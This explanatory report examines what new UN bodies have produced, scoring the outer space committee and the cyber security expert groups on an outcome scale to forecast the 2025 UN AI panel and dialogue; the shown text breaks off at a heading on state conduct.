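# What new UN dialogues and expert panels achieve, and what to expect of those on AI

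## What these UN bodies are and how their results can be scored

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 member states. When those states face a problem that no existing body handles, they often create a new one to discuss it, study it or write rules for it. They did so for satellites in the late 1950s and for cyber attacks in the 2000s. In 2025 the UN Secretariat, its permanent staff, supported more than 240 intergovernmental committees and forums, according to the UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Over the previous decade states had created more than 60 such bodies and closed more than 50.

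Some of these bodies wrote treaties, while others met for years and produced little. The purpose of scoring their results is to forecast what new bodies will produce, particularly the two on AI that the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other groups.

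### How the UN creates a body

Most of these bodies begin with a General Assembly resolution. Article 22 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allows the Assembly to set up "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary". *Article 22*, a United Nations legal study, lists how the Assembly has used that power. One exception is the expert group on autonomous weapons, which works under a weapons convention and answers to the states that have joined it.

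A body's mandate is the text that says what it may do and for how long. A full mandate sets the body's task, membership, lifetime and decision rule. Resolution 77/250 of December 2022 is a good model because it does all of this in two paragraphs. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces its terms. The Assembly called for an expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space, to recommend the main elements of a legally binding agreement. Up to 25 states could take part, and 24 of them nominated experts. The group had a two-week session in each of 2023 and 2024 and had to operate by consensus.

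A body's task matters most, since it limits what the body can deliver even if everything goes well. In 2001 states wanted a study on tracing illegal small arms. The 23 experts who carried it out agreed at their first meeting that their job was to report on whether an international agreement was feasible and that they had no authority to negotiate one, according to *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*, a tracker by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. They finished in June 2003 by recommending that states negotiate an agreement.

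UN bodies often have no clear end date. The United Nations found that more than 85% of its active mandates, including many that create no body, contain no instructions on review or termination. Even where instructions exist, states tend to renew mandates by default, so a body's survival is weak evidence of its usefulness. Member states have since agreed, in the UN General Assembly's *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026), to put review clauses in all new mandates. Existing mandates stay valid until they expire or are fulfilled, changed or retired.

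### Four types of body

The UN sorts its subsidiary bodies largely by title, into boards, commissions, committees, councils and panels, and working groups, as the United Nations' *Subsidiary organs of the General Assembly* shows. Titles are a poor guide to what a body does, so it is more useful to sort by function:

- A standing committee has no end date and takes up new questions as they come. Example: the UN Disarmament Commission, which dates from 1952 and makes recommendations on disarmament.
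- An expert or working group takes one question, usually for a fixed term. Example: the 24-state group on an arms race in outer space.
- A discussion forum brings people together to exchange views and has no power to make rules. Example: the yearly Internet Governance Forum.
- A scientific panel assesses published research for governments and does not negotiate rules. Example: the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, a panel in all but name.

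Expert and working groups come in two main forms. In a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a limited number of governments each name an expert. Most have 15 to 25 members. Among the disarmament groups that NTI tracks, the one on verification had 16 and the first on the UN's arms register had 25. The group on autonomous weapons is an exception because all parties to its convention are members, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. An open-ended working group (OEWG) is open to every UN member state. "Open-ended" refers to the membership, so an OEWG can still have a strict deadline.

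### What consensus means

Many of these bodies decide by consensus. In UN practice this means adopting a text without a vote when no state formally objects, according to a note on procedure by the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2007). A state can criticize a text without blocking consensus. In 1987 France let the commission recommend a draft convention on bills of exchange by consensus, but put on record that the draft's shortcomings would discourage states from joining. Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a UN guide for student simulations.

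A single member's power to stop a text depends on the body's rules. In the General Assembly, one objecting member can only force a vote, which it may well lose. The 2026 resolution on mandates passed by 168 votes to 4, as Global Issues reported in *UN80* (2026). Members of many smaller bodies can also demand a vote, even if the body has agreed to work by consensus. UNCITRAL, drawing on UN legal opinions, notes an exception for bodies whose rules formally allow decisions only by consensus. The majority can't resort to a vote there, so a mandate that says "by consensus" can let any one member block a text.

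The consensus rule is not always applied strictly. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts this episode and other cases of chairs bringing down the gavel while delegates were still asking to speak. A forecaster should not count on a chair doing this, because it takes nerve and probably works better against a small state than a large one.

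### From adopted text to law in force

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be legally binding. It may be called a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement" with the same legal force. General Assembly resolutions and most declarations are recommendations to states. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, for example, is not binding, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, which gives both examples.

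News reports often say that states have "agreed" a treaty, which can refer to any of four stages. The guide separates them as follows.

A conference or the General Assembly first adopts a treaty, which fixes its wording but does not yet bind any state. A state that then signs the treaty shows that it intends to continue, and must not act against the treaty's purpose in the meantime. For most large treaties, it accepts the obligations only later, through ratification, the formal act of consent. This gives its government time to seek approval at home and pass any necessary laws. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty typically enters into force once a fixed number of states have consented, and it then binds only the states that have consented.

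A treaty can take many years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for treaties, dates from 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurred. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that share.

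The UN's own figures give a rough estimate of how likely a UN committee is to still exist in ten years. The UN had more than 240 bodies in 2025, up by eight from somewhat over 230 a decade earlier, and states closed more than 50 in between. The base rate of closure was therefore roughly one in five, which gives a committee about a four in five chance of surviving. This estimate is better than a guess, but it is crude because some of the closed bodies may also have opened within the decade.

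Forecasters start from such a base rate because it is easy to read too much into the details of a single case. Every new body has an urgent subject, committed supporters and a hopeful founding speech, which can make success seem likely. The bodies that failed had these too, and a base rate includes those failures. Forecasters then adjust the base rate as far as the evidence on the particular case justifies. For example, they might raise it if the new body is allowed to negotiate rules and most of the earlier ones were not.

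It is hard to choose the right class. An expert group with an end date in its mandate will very likely close on schedule, so the four-in-five figure, which mixes such groups with permanent committees, would be badly wrong for it. A narrower class fits better but may hold only five or six cases, and a single unusual one can then shift the rate a lot. There is no neutral way to choose. Two people may agree on every fact about a new scientific panel and still disagree about it, only because one compares it with the UN's climate panel and the other with expert groups in general.

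### The outcome scale

Counting outcomes across subjects as different as forests and cyber security requires a common measure. All the cases are scored on one five-grade scale, from the most demanding grade to the least.

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Binding rules | States adopted a treaty or protocol that the body drafted, or whose main elements it worked out. |
| Non-binding text | Governments agreed on norms, principles, guidelines or a compact that the body drafted, or whose main elements it worked out. |
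| Influential report | Documents show that the body's report shaped a later agreement, law or programme. |
| Continuation only | The body still meets, or states have renewed it, and it passes none of the tests above. |
| Nothing | The body has ended and passes none of the tests above. |

The clearest examples of the top grade are cases where the Assembly asked for a treaty from the outset. In December 2000 it set up a committee to write a convention against corruption, and in 2003 it adopted the text. A treaty counts once it is adopted, because a UN body can deliver the text but each state decides whether to ratify it. This is generous to treaties that few states join, so each case also includes a note on whether the treaty is in force.

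To earn the second grade, the text has to address how states should behave. A resolution that only schedules the next meeting does not qualify, and neither does a summary that a chair issues in a personal capacity, since no government has agreed to it.

An episode in the United Nations study of Article 22 shows the difference between the second and third grades. A group of legal experts wrote a report on crimes by UN officials and experts on mission, and in 2006 the Assembly created a committee to consider it. The committee drafted two resolutions, which the Assembly adopted, recommending that states investigate such crimes and, where appropriate, prosecute. The committee is graded "non-binding text" because it drafted the resolutions, and the legal experts are graded "influential report" because the committee's mandate names their report.

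The same line keeps nearly all scientific panels out of the top two grades, because they supply evidence and leave the drafting to others. The grades rank results by legal weight, so a panel at the third grade may have changed the world more than a committee at the second.

"Continuation only" is a low grade because UN bodies are often renewed automatically. NTI's *United Nations General Assembly* records that the Disarmament Commission continued through 17 years of deadlock before its members reached consensus in 2017. Those 17 years on their own would earn this grade. A group scores "nothing" if it publishes a sound report and closes, and no later text refers to or draws on its work.

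At 5, 10 and 20 years after its creation, each body receives the highest grade whose test it passes. Three dates are necessary because a single score would favour older bodies, which have had longer to succeed. A body cannot lose one of the top three grades once it has earned it, but it can lose "continuation only" by closing with no result. Because only the highest grade counts, one success outweighs any number of failures. The Assembly's committee on terrorism, created in 1996, scores "binding rules" for a convention on nuclear terrorism, even though in 2009 the Assembly was still telling it to continue work on a comprehensive terrorism convention.

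A body gets credit for rules that states later adopt in another forum only if documents show that the rules drew on its work, such as a negotiating mandate that cites its report or a draft that repeats its wording. A shared subject is not enough. This requirement will miss some real influence, such as what diplomats learn from each other over years of meetings. It also cannot show that a treaty would have failed without the body. For example, the UN General Assembly had already decided that it wanted a convention when it created the corruption committee. The scale also doesn't measure whether states obey the rules they adopt, which is closer to the "outcomes and impact" that the Assembly now wants its reviews to examine.

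Each case below ends with its score. If a body is too young to be scored at one of the three dates, that entry is blank. For example, a forum from 2018 has a five-year score but no ten-year score yet.

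## The outer space committee: five treaties, then guidelines

The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a standing UN committee, drafted five treaties in its first two decades and has drafted none since 1979. Its later texts are principles and guidelines, which states follow voluntarily. COPUOS has worked by consensus since 1962, so consensus alone can't explain why it stopped drafting treaties.

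### From Sputnik to a working committee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could do this could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within six weeks the General Assembly called for space to be used only for peaceful purposes.

*Widening the horizons of outer space law* (Masson-Zwaan, 2023) recounts that both powers wanted the UN to handle the subject but disagreed about how. In November 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a new UN agency, while the United States and 19 other states proposed a temporary committee. The Soviet Union then dropped that proposal and accepted a committee, but the two sides could not agree on its members. The Soviet Union withdrew its draft, and the American one passed by 54 votes to 9, with 18 abstentions.

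The resulting ad hoc committee had 18 members, but five did not take part. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused, and India and the United Arab Republic (then a union of Egypt and Syria) stayed away. The other 13 reported in June 1959. They observed that satellites had been crossing over countries on the assumption that this was allowed, and suggested that a general rule might be forming that space is free for all states to explore and use. No state challenged this, including the five that had not taken part.

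In December 1959 the Assembly made the committee permanent, with 24 members. The Soviet boycott continued until 1962, when the committee began working by consensus. Consensus suited the Soviet Union, which would have lost most votes.

In December 1963, the Assembly adopted the committee's first important text, the Declaration of Legal Principles. One of its nine principles banned claiming territory in space. Another settled a dispute about private companies. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under the compromise, companies may operate there, but their government must authorize and supervise them and is responsible for what they do. American and Soviet negotiators had worked out much of the declaration in private and agreed to oppose amendments from other states.

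### How the Outer Space Treaty was reached

The declaration was not binding, and the committee made little progress towards a treaty for the next two and a half years. The main treaty then took only seven months.

On 11 May 1966, three months after a Soviet probe landed on the Moon, the United States sent the Soviet Union a 12-point outline for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet Union asked the Assembly to take up the subject, and on 16 June both governments submitted full drafts. The American draft still covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space and turned the 1963 declaration into binding law.

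The committee's Legal Subcommittee began work on the two drafts on 12 July. Most members preferred the broader Soviet version, and the United States accepted it. In return, the Soviet Union accepted American provisions on scientific freedom and was ready to accept access to installations on the Moon. The subcommittee soon agreed on what became the treaty's first nine articles.

The talks then stalled over tracking stations, the ground sites that follow spacecraft. The Soviet Union wanted any state that gave one country such facilities to offer the same to every other spacefaring party. Almost no state outside the Soviet bloc would accept this, but the Soviet Union refused to continue without it. Further meetings of the subcommittee and the full committee in September did not resolve the dispute.

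On 22 September 1966 the United States offered to hold direct talks with the Soviet Union about tracking from American territory. By 4 October the Soviet Union had a revised draft with a compromise on tracking, and the two governments settled the remaining points by 8 December. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December. It opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October.

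### How much credit the committee deserves

The committee contributed a good deal to the treaty. Its 1963 declaration already contained nearly all of the provisions, and its subcommittee turned two competing drafts into a mostly agreed text within weeks. Masson-Zwaan also gives great credit to Manfred Lachs, the Polish lawyer who chaired the subcommittee. His skill probably helped, though the tracking dispute ended only after one government made the other a direct offer.

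Other members had much less influence. In July 1966 the Indian delegate brought his own complete draft treaty, but a Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of upsetting the American-Soviet talks. Chad, a committee member, missed all of that year's sessions. The White House gave the final text to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 9 December, six days before it reached delegates in the Assembly's First Committee. They approved it within two days and had no real chance to change it.

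The two powers could also make space law without the committee. In 1963 they and Britain negotiated a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It had 126 parties in January 2025, ten more than the Outer Space Treaty, according to COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

The committee therefore deserves credit for much of the treaty's content, and probably for making it easier for other states to accept, but much less for the treaty's existence. The case easily passes the test for "binding rules", though it mainly shows what a UN committee can do once the leading powers want an agreement.

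### Four more treaties, and one that few states joined

The next four treaties expanded on the first. The table gives the number of parties to each, using Masson-Zwaan's figures for 2018 and the committee's for 2025.

| Treaty | Main content | In force | Parties, January 2018 | Parties, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No territorial claims; no weapons of mass destruction in orbit; states answer for their companies | 1967 | 107 | 116 |
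| Rescue Agreement (1968) | States help astronauts in distress and return them and fallen objects | 1968 | 96 | 100 |
| Liability Convention (1972) | Launching states pay for damage | 1972 | 95 | 100 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | States register what they launch | 1976 | 67 | 76 |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | The Moon's resources are "the common heritage of mankind" | 1984 | 17 | 17 |

The Outer Space Treaty has since gained at least one more party, Malaysia, which ratified it in October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*.

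States can sit on the committee without joining its treaties. In 2025, 18 of its 104 members were not parties to the Outer Space Treaty, as the Secure World Foundation's *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties* (2025) shows. The foundation is a non-profit that attends the committee as an observer.

The first four treaties bind all the major space powers, but some of their rules are hard to apply. Under the Liability Convention, a state pays for damage on the ground or to aircraft whether or not it was at fault. It pays for a collision in orbit only if it was at fault. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, argues that fault is almost impossible to prove because states have never agreed on a standard of care in orbit. The best-known claim under the convention was for damage on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian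 dollars after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978.

Unlike the other four treaties, the Moon Agreement doesn't bind the states most likely to mine the Moon, because none of its 17 parties is a major spacefaring power, as Sandler points out. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously, and it entered into force because it needed only five ratifications. Saudi Arabia left the agreement in January 2024.

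The main obstacle was the Moon Agreement's call for parties to share the benefits of the Moon's resources equitably. States that planned to extract those resources had little reason to accept this. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar one in 2017. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles for lunar exploration, also treat extraction as lawful. They had 59 signatories by December 2025, more than three times the number of parties to the Moon Agreement.

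The Moon Agreement still counts as "binding rules" on the outcome scale, and being in force makes it look more effective than it is.

### Principles and guidelines since 1979

After 1979 the committee went back to non-binding texts. The Assembly adopted principles on satellite television in 1982, on observing the Earth from space in 1986 and on nuclear power in spacecraft in 1992. In 1996 it adopted a declaration on cooperation for the benefit of all states, particularly developing ones. The 1982 principles passed by a vote, over the opposition of the United States and several of its allies.

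Three further resolutions, in 2004, 2007 and 2013, gave advice on applying the treaties. They dealt with which state counts as having launched an object, how to register objects and how to write national space laws. Each says that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaties. Masson-Zwaan finds this somewhat regrettable, since the resolutions could otherwise have settled the meaning of some of the treaties' vaguer terms.

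The committee's debris guidelines of 2007 responded to a practical danger. Even a small fragment can destroy a satellite at orbital speed, and each collision creates more fragments. The seven guidelines ask states and operators to:

- release less debris in normal operations;
- design spacecraft so that they do not break up in use;
- lower the risk of collisions;
- avoid destroying objects on purpose;
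- use up or vent leftover fuel, which can explode;
- clear low orbits once a mission ends;
- clear the high orbit that many communications satellites use.

The committee took most of the technical content from guidelines that the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a group of national space agencies, issued in 2002. This made agreement easier because the agencies that would apply the rules had already accepted most of them.

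The sustainability guidelines took longer. A working group started on them in 2010 and agreed on a first set in 2016. In 2018 members agreed on a preamble and nine more guidelines, but could not agree to send them to the Assembly. The committee adopted the preamble and 21 guidelines in 2019, according to a United Nations meeting record. Under two of the guidelines, operators should share contact details and check for possible collisions throughout a controlled flight. According to the same record, an expert group on an arms race in space had failed to agree on a report.

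The committee is now trying to agree on principles for space resources, the subject on which the Moon Agreement failed. The Legal Subcommittee put the topic on its agenda in 2016 and later set up a working group, which is drafting recommended principles and is due to finish in 2027. Any result would not be binding. The United States told the subcommittee in April 2026 that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues in space, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Because the committee decides by consensus, that position rules out a sixth treaty for now.

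### The 2026 session

By 2026 the committee was struggling to agree even on a report of its own meeting. Its yearly session ran from 10 to 18 June in Vienna, and 84 states attended. The committee had 110 members, six more than the year before. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes what went wrong.

One dispute was over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February in favour of "countries in special situations". Delegates offered several alternatives in June, but China and others insisted on the original term.

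Work on substance also stalled. The sustainability working group could not agree on all of its work plan and will try again in February 2027. An expert group could not agree on draft recommendations for carrying out the guidelines on contact details and collision checks, which the committee had adopted by consensus seven years earlier. States also could not agree to hold a major UN space conference in 2027, although many supported it and Austria had offered a significant sum to host it.

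Delegates spent the last afternoon going through the draft report paragraph by paragraph, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026). The United States wanted to separate the committee's decisions, which it estimated at only about 15, from summaries of what states had said. Russia and Ukraine argued over a sentence about a training centre run by the Russian space agency's academy. Egypt regretted that the draft left out developing countries.

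Delegates kept working after the interpreters left and agreed on the sections on procedure and decisions. The chair then offered to write up the discussions as a personal summary, a solution the Legal Subcommittee had already used. China and Egypt supported the proposed wording, but the United States rejected it as drafted.

The committee's session ended without a consensus report, which left it with no agreed agenda or schedule for 2027. Italy, which held the chair, was to seek agreement on these before the General Assembly took up the matter in October. An earlier sign of trouble came in 2024, when the Legal Subcommittee produced only a "procedural report", according to the document list in *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026), a page by the UN's space office, UNOOSA.

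### Why the treaties stopped

Martinez blames the recent difficulties on rivalry between the major powers, the committee's growth and the UN's shortage of cash. The shortage cut the session from eight days to seven and delayed some documents until the last afternoon. It certainly made agreement harder in 2026, but it can't explain a change that began in 1979.

The committee's size is a more plausible explanation, but it probably slows the committee down more than it determines what kind of text it produces. The committee had 28 members when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, and now has almost four times as many. More members bring more varied interests, and Martinez says that texts have to be watered down to satisfy them all. But the committee stopped making treaties when it still had fewer than 50 members, and it was able to adopt the sustainability guidelines in 2019 with more than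 90. The fights on the last day in 2026 were also mostly between long-standing members, including the United States, China and Russia.

Rivalry alone doesn't explain the shift from treaties to guidelines either, because the treaties date from the Cold War. In 1966 the two rivals that dominated space both wanted rules, because each feared what the other might do there. They also gave up little by agreeing not to claim the Moon, since nobody could yet occupy it. Today an agreement would also need China, and the United States sees no need for new treaties.

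Commercial stakes best fit the timing of the shift from treaties to guidelines. The first four treaties mainly dealt with safety, responsibility and territory. The fifth dealt with who profits, and it was the first that the major powers didn't join. But commerce also creates demand for rules, since satellite companies want to avoid collisions and mining companies want secure ownership. Sandler notes that even rules on debris and collisions, which are widely seen as necessary, have no clear route into binding law. A new treaty would be an all-or-nothing bargain because it would have to satisfy more than 110 states with different priorities, some on arms control and others on sharing profits.

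The explanation that best fits the committee's whole record is that it writes treaties when the leading space powers want to be bound and little money is at stake. Those conditions held for about a decade. Masson-Zwaan mentions a lack of political will, sometimes called "treaty fatigue", but this describes the shift from treaties to guidelines more than it explains it.

### Whether guidelines become law at home

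Defenders of the committee reply that guidelines can become binding through national law. The Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorize and supervise its companies' space activities, so a government can make a voluntary guideline a condition of a launch licence. A company that ignores the guideline may then lose its licence.

This has happened in France, for example, where the space law of 2008 and the technical rules that followed in 2011 require operators to limit debris. Canada, the Czech Republic and Germany started a compendium of such national standards, which the committee's members keep adding to. China reported to the 2026 session on how it carries out the 2019 guidelines.

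It is harder to show that the committee caused these laws. The French rules require operators to clear low orbits within 25 years of a mission's end. That figure is from the space agencies' 2002 guidelines and is not in the committee's version. In 2022 the United States set a five-year limit for satellites licensed by its communications regulator, which is much stricter than anything the committee has agreed. National regulators seem to draw on the agencies' technical work and their own judgement at least as much as on UN texts.

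Guidelines also fail where a government has a strong reason to ignore them. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, despite the guideline against deliberate destruction, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments. Officials from several space agencies told Sandler they apply the 2019 guidelines according to a "cost-benefit" assessment. The guidelines help spread good practice among willing operators, but they are a weak substitute for a treaty when interests conflict.

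### Score

The count starts with the permanent committee, created in December 1959. Starting with the ad hoc committee, created a year earlier, would give the same grades.

| Age | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (1964) | Non-binding text | The 1963 Declaration of Legal Principles |
| 10 years (1969) | Binding rules | The Outer Space Treaty and the Rescue Agreement, both in force |
| 20 years (1979) | Binding rules | All five treaties; the Moon Agreement, adopted that December, entered into force in 1984 |

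The later decline does not affect the score. A committee created in 1980 with this one's output since then would have scored "non-binding text" at all three dates.

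## The cyber security expert groups: four reports from six attempts

Between 2004 and 2021, six UN groups of government experts studied how states should behave in cyberspace, and four of them agreed on reports. The most important report, from 2015, set out eleven voluntary norms. States have since agreed on notes explaining the norms, a directory of emergency contacts and a permanent forum, but they have added no norms and have no treaty on state conduct.

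Russia brought the subject of cyber security to the UN in 1998 with a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. The expert groups that followed worked by consensus. They could study threats and recommend responses, but none had a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### The six groups

The table draws on UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019) and, for the last group's report, on *Incremental Progress or Circular Motion?*, a commentary by the Swiss-based non-profit ICT4Peace.

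| Years | Members | Result | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No consensus | Experts discussed military effects, and whether to cover the content of information or only the networks that carry it |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Report | Called for talks on norms, measures to build confidence, and help for poorer countries |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Report | International law applies in cyberspace |
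| 2014–2015 | 20 | Report | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | No consensus | The draft failed over self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Report | Notes explaining the eleven norms |

The groups' size doesn't explain their results, since there were successes and failures among both the groups of 15 and the groups of 25. Membership doesn't explain much either, since Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States sat in all six, so the main rivals could always block each other.

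### International law applies

The 2013 group, which included the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability" (United Nations, *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2013). No earlier group had explicitly recognised this, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

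The experts also concluded that a state has jurisdiction over the computer infrastructure on its territory. It must answer for wrongful acts attributable to it, and must not use proxies, such as criminal hackers, to commit them. They added that efforts to improve security must respect human rights.

The experts left open how the law applies and recommended further study. For example, they did not say when a cyber attack is serious enough to justify a military response. Most of the later disputes have been about how the law applies.

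### The eleven norms

The 2015 group had 20 members. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains the norms they recommended. In summary, states should:

- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and to prevent harmful practices;
- look at all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible;
- not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts;
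- help each other to prosecute criminals and terrorists who use these technologies;
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
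- keep the supply chain for technology secure and try to stop the spread of malicious tools;
- encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share remedies;
- not harm another state's emergency response teams, which deal with cyber incidents, or use their own teams for attacks.

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is narrower than it looks. It covers only activity that already breaks a state's legal obligations, and states disagree about what those are. It also requires damage or impairment, so a state that hides malware in a rival's power grid for later use could argue that it has not yet breached the norm.

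In December 2015 the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to be guided by the report. Every member state had thereby endorsed what the 20 experts recommended, though it still had no legal force.

### Why the 2017 talks failed

The next group had 25 members and met four times between August 2016 and June 2017, as the United Nations recorded. It broke down over three additions to the legal part of its report:

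- Self-defence: the right, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, to respond with force to an armed attack.
- Countermeasures: acts that would normally be illegal, but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Hacking back is the standard example.
- International humanitarian law: the law of war, which protects civilians and limits how armed forces may fight.

The 2015 group had avoided the same disputes with vague wording. Its members said the UN Charter applied in its entirety, which implied a right of self-defence without naming it. They also listed principles from the law of war, such as the distinction between soldiers and civilians, without naming that body of law. *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), an analysis on the US legal website Just Security, describes these compromises. In 2017 Western experts wanted the points spelled out, and a few states refused.

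Cuba publicly objected that the draft treated malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack, and that applying the law of war would legitimise military action in cyberspace. It also wanted states to settle incidents together instead of retaliating alone. Russia and China reportedly objected to the draft too.

Just Security finds these arguments legally weak. Very few cyber operations would amount to an armed attack, and the law of war limits how states fight without making it legal to start a war. But the article gives a practical reason for Cuba's position. A state may retaliate only if it can identify the attacker, which is much easier for states with advanced technical skills. The disputed rights would therefore have helped the United States far more than Cuba.

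The American expert, Markoff (2017), concluded in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* that the objectors believed they were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions". This is a negotiator's view of the other side's motives, so it deserves some caution. Her statement is better evidence of what was lost when the group failed to agree. The experts had made progress on how to carry out the norms and on confidence-building, but they lost that work too because the whole report required consensus.

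### Opening the talks to all states

In December 2018 the General Assembly created two bodies to work on cyber security at the same time. Russia and its allies sponsored an open-ended working group for all member states, and the United States sponsored a sixth expert group.

Both groups succeeded, partly by setting aside the hardest question, which was how the law of war applies. The working group reached consensus in March 2021 by limiting its report to points that every state accepted and leaving the law of war to a summary that the chair issued in a personal capacity. The expert group finished in May 2021. Its report mentioned the law of war but called for further study of "how and when" its principles apply, and added that recalling them did not encourage conflict. Cuba's absence from the expert group this time may have helped, though Russia and China were members.

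A second working group held eleven sessions from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. Its most practical result is a directory, opened in May 2024, of diplomats and technical experts whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. The group also endorsed eight voluntary confidence-building measures, according to the Stimson Center (2025), a US think tank.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after the chair cut many of the disputed passages. The cuts included a checklist for carrying out the norms and a plan for a permanent subgroup on international law. European states and the United States, which wanted more discussion of existing law, had worried that the subgroup would be used to propose a new treaty, according to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025). Egypt, which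 had wanted the subgroup, called its omission "very alarming".

Accounts differ on how much the report still covers international law. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, and the Stimson Center found that the final edits removed earlier agreed language reaffirming that international law applies. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, reads the report as reaffirming that it does. Switzerland and the United States welcomed the report's remaining references to the law of war.

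Several governments joined the consensus but recorded serious objections, which the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) collects. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they mentioned gender or the UN's development goals. More important for the process, Russia called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to cyberspace unacceptable and said the next body should develop binding rules, although it had belonged to the group that agreed in 2013 that international law applies.

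### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The next body is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum open to all member states. It decides by consensus and will hold plenary sessions every year and a review conference every five years. Two thematic groups will hold more technical discussions, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build their defences.

Its first dispute was over how to appoint the leaders of those groups. At the organisational session in March 2026 the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, proposed to appoint them herself after consulting states. The European Union, Egypt and Senegal supported this. Russia, China, Iran and others wanted member states to approve each appointment by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. By the July plenary López had confirmed four leaders, from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the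 Netherlands. Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to the method, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

The plenary met from 20 to 24 July and agreed on agendas for 2026 and 2027. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. States also argued over outside participation. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that member states had blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that had applied to take part. Any one state could block an organisation without giving a reason. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

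A permanent body saves states from repeatedly negotiating over what should replace the current one. But EU Cyber Direct points out that the working groups produced agreed texts largely because their time was running out. The Global Mechanism has no such deadline, and a review conference several years away seems a weak substitute.

### Who uses the norms

Governments refer to the norms when they accuse each other of cyber attacks. In July 2021 the European Union said that attacks from Chinese territory, including the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers, contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed. In September 2022 the United States cited the norm on critical infrastructure when it blamed Iran for an attack on the Albanian government's systems. These statements show that governments use the norms as a shared standard outside the UN, but not that the accused states changed their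 behaviour.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the eleven norms in principle in 2018 and later developed a checklist for carrying them out. According to the Stimson Center, more than 35 states and the African Union have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. The center gives the second working group some of the credit. These statements may eventually do more to settle the legal questions than another UN report, because each commits a government to a position that others can quote back to it.

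The contacts directory is harder to assess. Russia, which proposed it, presents it as proof that consensus works. Digital Watch reports that states have given very mixed feedback on its use. The UN tests whether the contacts respond, but the directory's value depends on whether it helps in a crisis.

### Whether states changed their conduct

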